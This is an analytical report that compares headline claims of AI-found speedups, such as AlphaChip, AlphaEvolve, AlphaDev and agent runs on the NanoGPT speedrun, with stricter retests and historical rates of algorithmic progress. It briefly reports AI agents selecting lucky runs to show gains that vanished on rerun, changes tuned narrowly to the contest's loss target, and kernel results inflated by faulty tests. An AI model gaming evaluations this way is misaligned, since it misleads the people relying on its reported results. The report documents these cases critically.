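No outside audit of AlphaChip's TPU results has been published. The closest substitute is a replication by another Google team, which reproduced the *Nature* results first with the original code and then with its own version. That makes a simple programming error less likely, but the team works for the company whose claim it was checking. *Nature*'s second review was independent of Google, but Goldie and colleagues don't report that the reviewers ran the method on TPU blocks.

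### What a company could disclose at little cost

Google has good reasons not to publish TPU blocks. The blocks would show competitors how its chips work, and they contain confidential details of the manufacturer's technology. Releasing the code alone took over a year because Google had to remove internal software and comply with export controls. Google's critics face similar limits. Cheng and colleagues had to report their 12-nanometer results as ratios to protect the manufacturer's information. Goldie and colleagues complain that Cheng's team did not share some of the files behind its 2023 results despite more than ten requests.

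But reporting ratios also shows how a company can publish a comparison without revealing a design. Three other kinds of information would cost little to release:

- Failed attempts: 25 layouts in Trillium would mean more if readers knew whether engineers had tried AlphaChip on 26 blocks or on 100, and why they rejected the others.
- Search cost: the total should include pre-training, failed runs and the time people spent preparing each block and correcting the result.
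- Baseline settings: for human layouts, this means how long the engineers worked and with which tools. For annealing, it means the allowed moves, the starting layouts and the number of runs.

Google could also run the missing experiment itself. The San Diego team's annealing program is public, and a run on BlackParrot costs about $36 at the cloud prices the team quotes. Running it on all 25 Trillium blocks at that price would cost about $900, plus the engineers' time to prepare the files and evaluate the layouts. Google could then publish only the ratios of wire length, power and lateness for each block.

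## Language-model training speed: AI agents against human records

The dispute over chip placement lasted so long partly because each side chose its own baselines and ran its own tests. People who train small language models can instead compare their methods in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, which produced the Muon optimizer. Anyone can submit a program that trains a model faster than the current record, and since late 2025 some submissions have come from AI agents.

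### The NanoGPT speedrun

The task is to train a language model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. Contributors all use eight H100 GPUs but may change the network's design, the optimizer, the kernels and most other things. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup, and the code for each is public.

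The baseline here is the best program that dozens of competitors have written, not one that a developer picked. The contest also corrects for differences between machines. In an example from METR (July 2026), a contributor reran the program that held the 86.10-second record, and it took 86.74 seconds. The new program took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, so the official record fell by the 0.52-second difference, to 85.58 seconds. Without this correction, the new program would have looked slower than the old one.

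The contest's model has only 124 million weights, and the gains from new optimizers shrink as models grow. Contestants also tune their programs to reach a loss of exactly 3.28, so some of their tricks may not help with any other target. But other improvements, such as Muon, have worked outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that his open-source training program nanochat reached the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 in 3.04 hours in January 2026, and that many of its latest improvements came from the speedrun.

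In METR's classification of the 77 records, techniques imported from elsewhere account for a 6.7x speedup, adapted or combined techniques for 3.0x, and new techniques for 1.6x. These multiply to roughly the total of 31x. So people also got most of their speedup from known ideas, although a third of the records since January 2025 introduced a new technique.

### Reproducing a known improvement

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce training-speed improvements that people had already made. In each of 19 tasks, an agent starts with the program behind one record and tries to match the next record. It gets either no hints or one or more of three hints: pseudocode (an outline of the new code), a plain-language description of the change, or a short paper about it. It then has 20 attempts to write and run a faster program.

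The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people cut the time from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent gets to 196, it has recovered 4 of the 20 seconds saved, or 20%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. With pseudocode as a hint, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%, and with all three hints and the best search method, 46%. But DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs.

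Agents did even worse when they had to build on their own work. In one experiment, o3-mini received all the hints and started each task from the program it had written for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

The other two models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four are several generations old, so the 20% result is weak evidence of how well current agents would do. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the model may have memorized the answers. When METR asked Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 about the speedrun, both could name specific records. In a run that started from the twelfth record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added a technique from the fourteenth.

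### Combining known methods

By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each together with a person:

| Record | Agent | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | divided the work among the GPUs more efficiently |
| 60 | Locus | merged the steps of the loss calculation into one kernel |
| 69 | Aster | improved how a kernel reads memory |
| 72 | Station | raised the lowest learning rate and trained on short sequences first |

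METR rates all four as real but fairly shallow improvements that apply or adapt known ideas. Many recent human records are no deeper, so four cases don't show that agents have worse ideas than people. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a problem people had overlooked for months. Nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

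*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for about two weeks on a separate track of the contest, where only the optimizer and related settings may change and the goal is to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Opus got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990. The 2% improvement took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $35,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. It may save less than 2% of training time, because the track doesn't count how long each step takes.

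The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods that people had published. One main component of the Opus record, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, came from a public submission. Opus found it only after the researchers restarted the agent, which then downloaded the latest submissions. The agents sometimes rejected a new optimizer without first retuning its learning rate, a mistake also found in the optimizer literature. They rarely tried removing anything, and a round of pruning at the researchers' request improved the Opus result by about 20 steps. People intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress.

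Later models did much better on the same track. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. By August 2026 the human record was 2,600, and the table shows how much of the gap of 690 steps some of the models closed:

| Model | Fewest steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
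| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

These are each model's best results, from runs of different lengths. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps and Opus 5 had reached 3,045, so most of Fable's lead came from continuing to improve for another week. GPT-5.5 did far worse here than in May, when it had more compute, human help and earlier results to build on.

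Fable 5 still needed 126 more steps than the human record. Known methods are enough to close most of a gap that people have already closed, so doing that doesn't require a new idea. The human record had fallen by 390 steps since the May comparison, though the people who set it may have used AI too.

### Finding a new improvement

In one round of the May experiment, Prime Intellect restricted the agents to ideas that passed a check for originality, and none of those ideas improved on the baseline. One of the speedrun's human contributors tried about 30 ideas in about three days. Most failed, but one, a new attention mechanism, cut the training time by 3.1%. The agents' result is weak evidence about what agents can do now, because it comes from a single round and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

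METR's July study compared the cost of a further improvement by an agent with the cost of one by a person. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and model use and started them from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. None of the models showed any knowledge of later records. When a program seemed faster, METR reran it at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which means these agents had only been selecting lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

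METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1%. On that estimate, $10,000 would buy a 4% improvement from people. The agents did relatively better on small budgets. Opus 4.8 was level with people at about $3,300, a budget METR calls its expenditure horizon, and fell behind after that. But this figure depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 level with people at | GPT-5.5 level with people at |
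|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The estimate of the human cost may well be too low. METR interviewed two contributors, who had spent 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. One of them also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which he spread across all 18 of his records. That adds 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work, so counting it could double the cost of human progress. The agents' costs, on the other hand, were probably too high, because the agents had 32 GPUs available at all times and computing made up 70 to 90% of the bill in most runs. METR expects a more efficient setup to cost less but not to produce larger gains.

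The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. Those ideas account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%. He rejected changes that fitted the target too closely, such as stopping part of the training once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. He liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by timing the parts of each step, but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

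Human improvements to the record are also small at this stage. djdumpling (2026) reports that three Yale students cut it by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%, to 81.2 seconds in May 2026, after dozens of failed experiments. An AI system from the company Recursive may have made a larger gain. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, it reached 77.5 seconds, against a human record of 79.7. That is 2.8% less time, or about 44 hours of human work at METR's rate. Because the same program's time can vary by 0.7% between machines, both programs need to be rerun on the same hardware to check the claim.

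### A check on a larger model

Karpathy tested whether an agent's improvements carry over to a larger model. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a coding agent in his system, autoresearch, ran 700 experiments on a small language model over two days. The agent changed the training code, ran it and kept the change if the result improved. It found 20 useful changes. Karpathy applied all of them to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

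adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, gives the times for nanochat to reach the level of GPT-2 as 2.02 hours before the changes and 1.80 hours after. This is 11% less time, or about 0.6% per change. One change fixed an oversight. Part of the network, the value embeddings, had no regularization, a standard technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The developers had missed this despite months of tuning.

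The test on a second, larger model rules out the possibility that all 20 changes suited only the small one, but the larger model is still small by industry standards. Nanochat's baseline time was also falling quickly before the agent started, from 3.04 hours at the end of January to 2.02 hours in March, a reduction of 34%. Nanochat therefore had room for sizeable gains, whereas a 1% gain on the speedrun takes a skilled person about two days of work.

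### Anthropic's 52x

The largest speedup comes from a test with a different kind of baseline. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

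Anthropic warns that the figure is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Suppose the starting code takes 520 seconds. The person's version would then take 130 seconds and Mythos Preview's version 10. A company whose engineers had already cut the same job to 10.5 seconds would get a speedup of only 1.05x from the model's version.

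The easy gains in the speedrun ran out quickly. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed cost about $200 of labor during the first 18 or so records, when contestants were mostly adopting known techniques, and $2,500 after that. Anthropic's test also avoids some of the difficulty of production training, which spreads the work over thousands of specialized chips. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* states that the test runs on ordinary processors.

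The comparison between models is more informative, because the starting code stayed the same while the speedup rose from 3x to 52x in under a year. This is strong evidence that the models became much better at optimizing code, and faster at it than people. It is weaker evidence that they can beat the best human code, because the person in the comparison had at most a day. Giving experts several weeks with the same code would be a fairer test.

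An agent that tunes code quickly can be useful even if it finds nothing that an expert would call new. Most research code never gets weeks of expert attention, and a researcher who needs a slow program only a few times can't justify spending two days tuning it. An agent that does the tuning overnight can save that researcher time.

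## AI-found gains beside the historical rate of algorithmic progress

People were reducing the compute needed to train language models long before AI systems began to help. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 2x to 60x, but even this wide range is enough to show how large most AI-found gains are by comparison.

### Measuring progress by the compute it saves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computing it took to reach the same performance in different years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) cites an early example. By 2019, training a classifier as good as AlexNet, the best neural network at classifying photographs in 2012, took 1/44 as much computing, an improvement of 1.7x a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms since a reference year.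 A laboratory that doubles its computing while its methods become three times as efficient has six times as much effective compute.

For algorithms in general, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They sorted the algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the rate at which the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Going from n² steps to n·log n, for example, cuts the work about 100-fold for a thousand items and 50,000-fold for a million. The rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the problem:

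| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement rates varied widely around the median. Nearly half of the families hardly improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone found a feasible method for a problem that had been intractable at any useful size.

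None of the speedups in the earlier sections would count by this standard. AlphaDev's sorting routines handle inputs of a fixed size, and the exponent of the 48-product matrix scheme is well above the lowest known. The standard is strict, though, since code that is 10% faster at every size also saves time. Optimization software is a closer comparison. Ho and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which, after correcting for hardware, solvers from 2020 were 9x as fast as those from about 2001 on one class of problems (12% a year) and 50x as fast on a harder class (23% a year).

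### Estimates for language models

Language models seem to have improved much faster. Ho and colleagues (2024) collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same few collections of text, and fitted a formula of this form to their losses:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. To represent progress, they let each weight and each token count for more every year, as if newer models were larger and had been trained on more text. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so the two gains multiply. If the value of a weight and the value of a token each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months. Their estimate of the actual halving time is also 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This corresponds to an efficiency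 gain of 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

The formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the 2024 study, calls this "clearly false" and cites a critique according to which the true growth rate may be up to nine times lower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a capability score that combines results from 38 benchmarks. They measured how much the score rises with compute alone, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe. On average, the score rose by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute increased. The best models gained another 0.297 points a year that extra compute didn't explain. A developer would need about 6 times as much compute,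 or e^(0.297/0.168), to match one year of that gain through compute alone.

That 6x estimate depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. Using the second Llama generation alone gives 4x. Using Llama 3.1 gives 20x, because compute accounts for less of those models' improvement and better methods therefore account for more. Together, the confidence intervals for the three generations span 1x to 50x.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can reach a level that some model has already reached. For each of a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line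 to the falling compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of 57x.

Each of these lines is based on two to eight models, and their rates range from 2.1x to about 30,000x. A commenter took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author replied that most of the rates were still well above 3x, and gave 20x as an overall guess. One pair of Alibaba models supports a high figure. A Qwen3 model outperformed a Qwen2.5 model seven and a half months older while using about a tenth of the training compute, which is a rate of roughly 40x a year.

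| Source | What it measures | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | benchmark scores of the most efficient models | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| MIRI | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x for its guess of 20x |
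| Epoch AI | author's guess for all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect later training, including training in step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning training reduces the pretraining compute needed, but the model then uses more compute for every answer. Developers can also train for the benchmarks themselves. Catch-up is faster still because a follower can train on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

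The 3x and 6x rates are more relevant for judging a new training method. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a close figure of 4x, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025.

### A few changes that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the steady stream of inventions that a rate of 3x a year suggests. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute, and all of them together, including the change of architecture, made training 7.9x more compute-efficient at that scale, compared with the 2024 study's implied gain of about 22,000x.

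They explain this by two changes that save more compute as models grow. The first was the move from LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used for training in 2023, the saving is 352x. The second was the "Chinchilla" rule, which changed how compute is split between a larger network and more text, and saves a further 3.7x. With everything else they could account for, the total saving is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

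On this account, much of the yearly gain came from spending more on training with methods that already existed, and the measured rate depends on the baseline. Current mixture-of-experts designs seem to improve by 63% a year as budgets grow when they are compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2x, with no yearly improvement.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million weights. Compute budgets in 2023 were roughly 100,000 times larger than those of the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that careful tuning at every size might make LSTMs scale better. If so, the undertuned baseline would have exaggerated the Transformer's advantage. Their total is also smaller than the earlier one by a factor of 6.5. The finding that gains depend on scale is more convincing than the exact figure of 88%.

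### Converting a gain into days

These rates make it possible to express a training gain as time. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls by r^(t/365) in t days. Setting this equal to a gain g and solving for t gives

t = 365 · ln(g)/ln(r)

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a gain of 1/0.99 = 1.0101. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, that gain equals 365 × 0.01005/1.0986 = 3.3 days of progress. The table applies the same formula to the gains in language model training efficiency from earlier sections. The last row shows human-designed optimizers for comparison.

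| Gain | What fell | Days at 2.1x a year | Days at 3x | Days at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini: 1% | time | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, NanoGPT speedrun: 1.5% | time | 7.4 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, optimizer track: 2,990 to 2,930 steps | steps | 10 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Karpathy's agent, nanochat: 2.02 to 1.80 hours | time | 57 | 38 | 23 |
| Lion on text from books, as announced: 2x | compute | 341 | 230 | 141 |
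| Lion on language models, in the larger retests: about 1x | tokens | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Muon and Soap at 1.2 billion weights: 1.1x | tokens | 47 | 32 | 19 |

The choice of rate matters less than the quality of the measurement. Even at 60x a year, the 1% gain would be worth nearly a day of progress, but Lion's gain fell from more than seven months of progress to zero when it was retested against a tuned baseline. The table omits Anthropic's 52x because it would convert to an implausible three and a half years of progress at 3x a year. Nanochat's gain is the largest AI-found gain that held up, though it too comes from a small model.

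The table leaves out AlphaDev's sorting routines because a faster sort doesn't reduce the compute that a language model needs to reach a given loss. It also leaves out the 0.7% of computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovers in Google's data centers, because this adds physical compute without changing the training method. Google Cloud lists it separately from the training gain. The 0.7% is better compared with the growth of training budgets, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 4.1x a year for notable models. At that rate, budgets grow by 0.7% in 1.8 days. The table also omits Klarna's doubled training speed and Meta's 25% gain on its own chip, because they concern other kinds of models and each company's own code.

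### How far the comparison holds

Three days of progress is three days of work by the entire field. If 5,000 people worldwide produce the 3x a year between them, 3.3 days of their joint output is about 45 person-years of work, which AlphaEvolve matched by tuning one kernel at one company. This comparison overstates AlphaEvolve's contribution, since many of those people work on ideas that fail or that a competitor has already found in secret. It still shows that the number of days is a poor measure of how productive the search was.

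Many small gains could also add up. A year of progress at 3x equals 109 separate cuts of 1%, or about two a week. In practice it would probably take more, because gains can overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they got 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x, about two-thirds as much on a logarithmic scale. If small AI-found gains overlapped to the same degree, a year's progress would take over 160 cuts of 1%. Gains in separate kernels may overlap less, because each one saves time in a different part of the job.

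The historical rates also include gains from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic". In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs and text collections from 2019 with later ones and found that the data mattered more, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. If data accounted for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, a total of 3x would leave 1.7x for algorithms, and the 1% would equal 6.7 days of progress instead of 3.3.

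The NanoGPT speedrun is a partial test of whether fast progress requires better data, because all contestants train on the same text. Training became 31x faster in about 22 months, or 6.5x a year, so fast progress is possible without better data, though most of the speedup came from known techniques.

The historical studies count operations, and a faster kernel does the same operations in less time, so by their definition AlphaEvolve's 1% equals zero days of progress. The studies also leave out human work of this kind, such as FlashAttention. The 3.3-day figure is still meaningful in terms of chip time, because the same amount of chip time now allows 1% more training. Hardware progress may be the better comparison for a kernel. Gundlach and colleagues put Moore's law, the long-run trend of improving chips, at 32x in ten years, and at that rate 1% equals 10.6 days of progress.

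The older 3x rate is a better baseline for human progress than a more recent estimate, even if it is too low for the present. For most of the period from 2012 to 2023, AI systems helped little with research on training. By 2025 they were writing and tuning code at the companies whose models set the trend, so a recent estimate already includes some of the AI contribution it would be compared with.

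The largest gains may be the hardest for an automated search to find. Searches like the one that found Lion start with small models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a change whose benefit grows with scale can look modest at that size. A search that keeps whatever scores best on small models could discard an advance as important as the Transformer and keep changes whose benefits fade as models grow. Testing candidates at several sizes and keeping those whose advantage grows could avoid this, but each candidate would take far more compute to test.

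## Announcements, press reports and expert assessments compared

Most readers see only a headline figure, often in a news report based on a company's announcement, and few convert a speedup into days of progress. The table lists twelve headline figures alongside the results of stricter comparisons.

| Case | Headline figure | Stricter comparison | Reason for the difference | Who found it, and when |
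|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev, sorting | up to 70% faster | 1.7% on long arrays | most of a long sort is other code | DeepMind, same paper |
| AlphaEvolve, 4x4 matrices | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | count holds, now for real matrices too; no running time | a count is not a time | Dumas and colleagues, within a month |
| Berkeley load balancer | 5x | about 3% less time per rearrangement | the balancer was already a small part of the job | readers questioned it in the discussion of the announcement |
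| Lion, language models | up to 2x less compute | about 1x | larger tests against a carefully tuned AdamW | outside researchers, first in 2023, more fully in 2025 |
| AI CUDA Engineer | 10x to 100x | 1.13x on average, for 52 typical tasks | faulty tests, wasteful reference code | users of X found the first fault within days |
| KernelEvolve, convolution on an H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x | the library had a faster routine | Meta, same paper |
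| AVO, attention kernel | up to 10.5% over FlashAttention-4 | 3.0% on average | best case against 80 input shapes | Nvidia, same paper |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | 23% | 1% of training time | the kernel takes about 5% of training | Google, same announcement |
| AlphaEvolve, data centers | 0.7% of capacity | 0.7% | none known | nobody outside Google can check |
| FunSearch, bin packing | 3.2% fewer bins | no gain over a tuned simple rule | best fit ignores the distribution of sizes | Herrmann and Pallez, about two years later |
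| AlphaChip against annealing | annealing's wires 14.4% longer | annealing's wires shorter in seven of nine public tests | a stronger version of annealing | Google researchers in 2022, outsiders from 2023 |
| Karpathy's agent, nanochat | 11% less training time | 11% | none, since he measured it on a larger model | Karpathy, same test |

All twelve cases were chosen because they are well documented. Disputes tend to produce more documents than undisputed successes, so the table can't be used to estimate how often claims are exaggerated.

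The headline and the smaller figure in the third column often measure different things, so the smaller figure doesn't make the headline false. In four rows, the developers published both figures in the same document. Where outsiders had to find the smaller figure, the delay depended mainly on how much computing a test required. Checking one of Sakana's kernels took a few minutes on a GPU, while retesting Lion properly meant training hundreds of language models.

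### AlphaDev from the paper to the press

Mankowitz and colleagues limit the 70% figure to sequences of exactly five elements. In the company's announcement, Mankowitz and Michi apply it to "shorter sequences". VentureBeat drops the words "up to" and reports a 70% increase in efficiency for short sequences, though further down it quotes Mankowitz giving a range of 2% to about 70%.

*AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, a newsletter article, gives some of the underlying times. The last two columns follow from them:

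| Numbers to sort | Old code | New code | Time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.43 ns | 1.96 ns | 64% | 2.8x |
| 5 | 6.79 ns | 1.98 ns | 71% | 3.4x |
| 16 | 10.5 ns | 9.5 ns | 10% | 1.1x |
| 262,144 | 61.4 ns | 60.8 ns | 1% | 1.01x |

The article presents these as times for the whole sort, but they are presumably times per number. Otherwise, the computer in the last row would be sorting more than 4,000 numbers per nanosecond, which is impossible. The times show that most of the gain has already disappeared at 16 numbers, a length that neither the paper's summary nor the announcement mentions.

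They also show that "70% faster" here means the running time fell by about 70%, which made the five-number routine more than three times as fast. Reading the phrase as 1.7 times the speed underestimates the gain. Nature's news report *DeepMind AI creates algorithms that sort data faster than those built by people* (2023) opens with "up to three times as fast", which is correct for the shortest lists. It also includes the most important caveat, that the saving on long lists is 1 to 2%, and explains that AlphaDev did not optimize the rest of the code.

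Axios' *AI speeds computer code building blocks* (2023) also includes the 1.7% figure, but it wrongly attributes the 70% gain to using 42 or 43 instructions instead of 46, and calls the result up to 70% faster than "the fastest existing algorithm". The best human code has 46 instructions, but the 70% was measured against the library's old code, which was slower.

Some sceptics made the same mistake in the other direction. In the comments on Slashdot's *AI System Devises First Optimizations To Sorting Code In Over a Decade*, one programmer calculated from the instruction counts that sorting three or five items would run "a whole clock cycle faster" and added "Revolutionary!" He missed the much larger gain that removing the branches gave the library's users.

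Publicity for the paper strengthened its wording more than its numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues write that human experts have not been able to optimize "many algorithms" further. VentureBeat reports that DeepMind considers this true of most algorithms. The journal's press release, which Nature Asia published in Japanese and English, gives no speed figure but claims that experts "cannot optimize" algorithms such as those for sorting "any further". Yet in 2022 a programmer's patch to the same C++ library had halved the time it takes to sort a long random array.

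DeepMind also promised in its announcement that new algorithms "will transform the foundations of computing". VentureBeat turned this prediction into an accomplished fact when it reported that DeepMind believes the achievement "revolutionizes computer science". The basis for that claim was a 1.7% gain for long arrays.

### AlphaEvolve and the "spectacular" headline

The AlphaEvolve announcement is more careful about matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues specify that the 48-multiplication method is for complex-valued 4x4 matrices and that Strassen's method had been the best known "in this setting". They also acknowledge that AlphaTensor's earlier improvement for 4x4 matrices worked only in binary arithmetic.

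The press did not repeat the restriction to complex numbers. *Nature* published a news report the same day, which Scientific American reprinted as *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. According to the report, AlphaEvolve's method is "in some cases" faster than the fastest known one, Strassen's. But DeepMind had counted multiplications and hadn't announced a running time, and Strassen's method is not the fastest known in theory. A podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, credits AlphaEvolve with "improving 50-year-old matrix multiplication algorithms" without even the qualifier "in some cases".

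Other press reports mention a "56-year record", which counts from Strassen's 1969 paper to 2025 and leaves out Kaporin's 2024 scheme. Failing to mention the complex numbers did little lasting harm, since a version for real matrices soon followed, but there is still no measurement to support the word "faster".

*Nature*'s original headline, as Davis quotes it, was "DeepMind unveils 'spectacular' general-purpose science AI". Mario Krenn, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, had called the paper "quite spectacular", but the headline applies the adjective to the system. "General-purpose" reflects the article's contrast between AlphaEvolve and systems like AlphaFold, which were designed for a single task. Later in the article, the mathematician Simon Frieder says he expects AlphaEvolve to be useful only for the "narrow slice" of tasks that code can solve.

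Davis calls "general-purpose" the exact opposite of the truth. That is too harsh, because the system has since worked on databases and warehouse routes, though each of those tasks needed a program that could score the answers. Scientific American's headline for the same article replaced one error with another by calling AlphaEvolve a chatbot, so the two headlines would have given different wrong ideas to readers who saw nothing else.

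Google DeepMind's customers can inflate figures too. In Google DeepMind's May update (2026), a technical lead at Schrödinger says the company's faster force calculations let its customers screen candidate molecules "in days rather than months". Even if those calculations accounted for all the screening time, a fourfold speedup would cut three months to about three weeks.

### Does the exaggeration start with the press release?

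Health research has better statistics on this than computing does. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Statements counted as exaggerated if they went further than the research paper, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

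| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news held for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for animal results (72% against 9%). It disappeared for advice, perhaps because adding sensible advice to a news story isn't always exaggeration.

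Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate some of the same findings. The two DeepMind cases don't settle the question either. AlphaDev fits the main pattern, since both the announcement and the news coverage used grand language. AlphaEvolve's matrix result is an exception, because news reports omitted a restriction that the announcement had included.

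The method also cannot detect exaggeration in the research papers themselves, which is a serious limitation for assessing algorithms. Sumner and colleagues judge news against the paper, and they warn that papers can exaggerate too. Lion's 2x and the 14.4% in AlphaChip's favor were both in the original papers, but neither result held up against a stronger baseline. A journalist who copied either figure exactly would still count as accurate.

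Of the health press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Caveats didn't noticeably reduce coverage either. Bratton and colleagues also found no significant effect on coverage, but they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. If health news is any guide, DeepMind could have put the 1.7% first without losing much attention.

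### Expert opinions and later evidence

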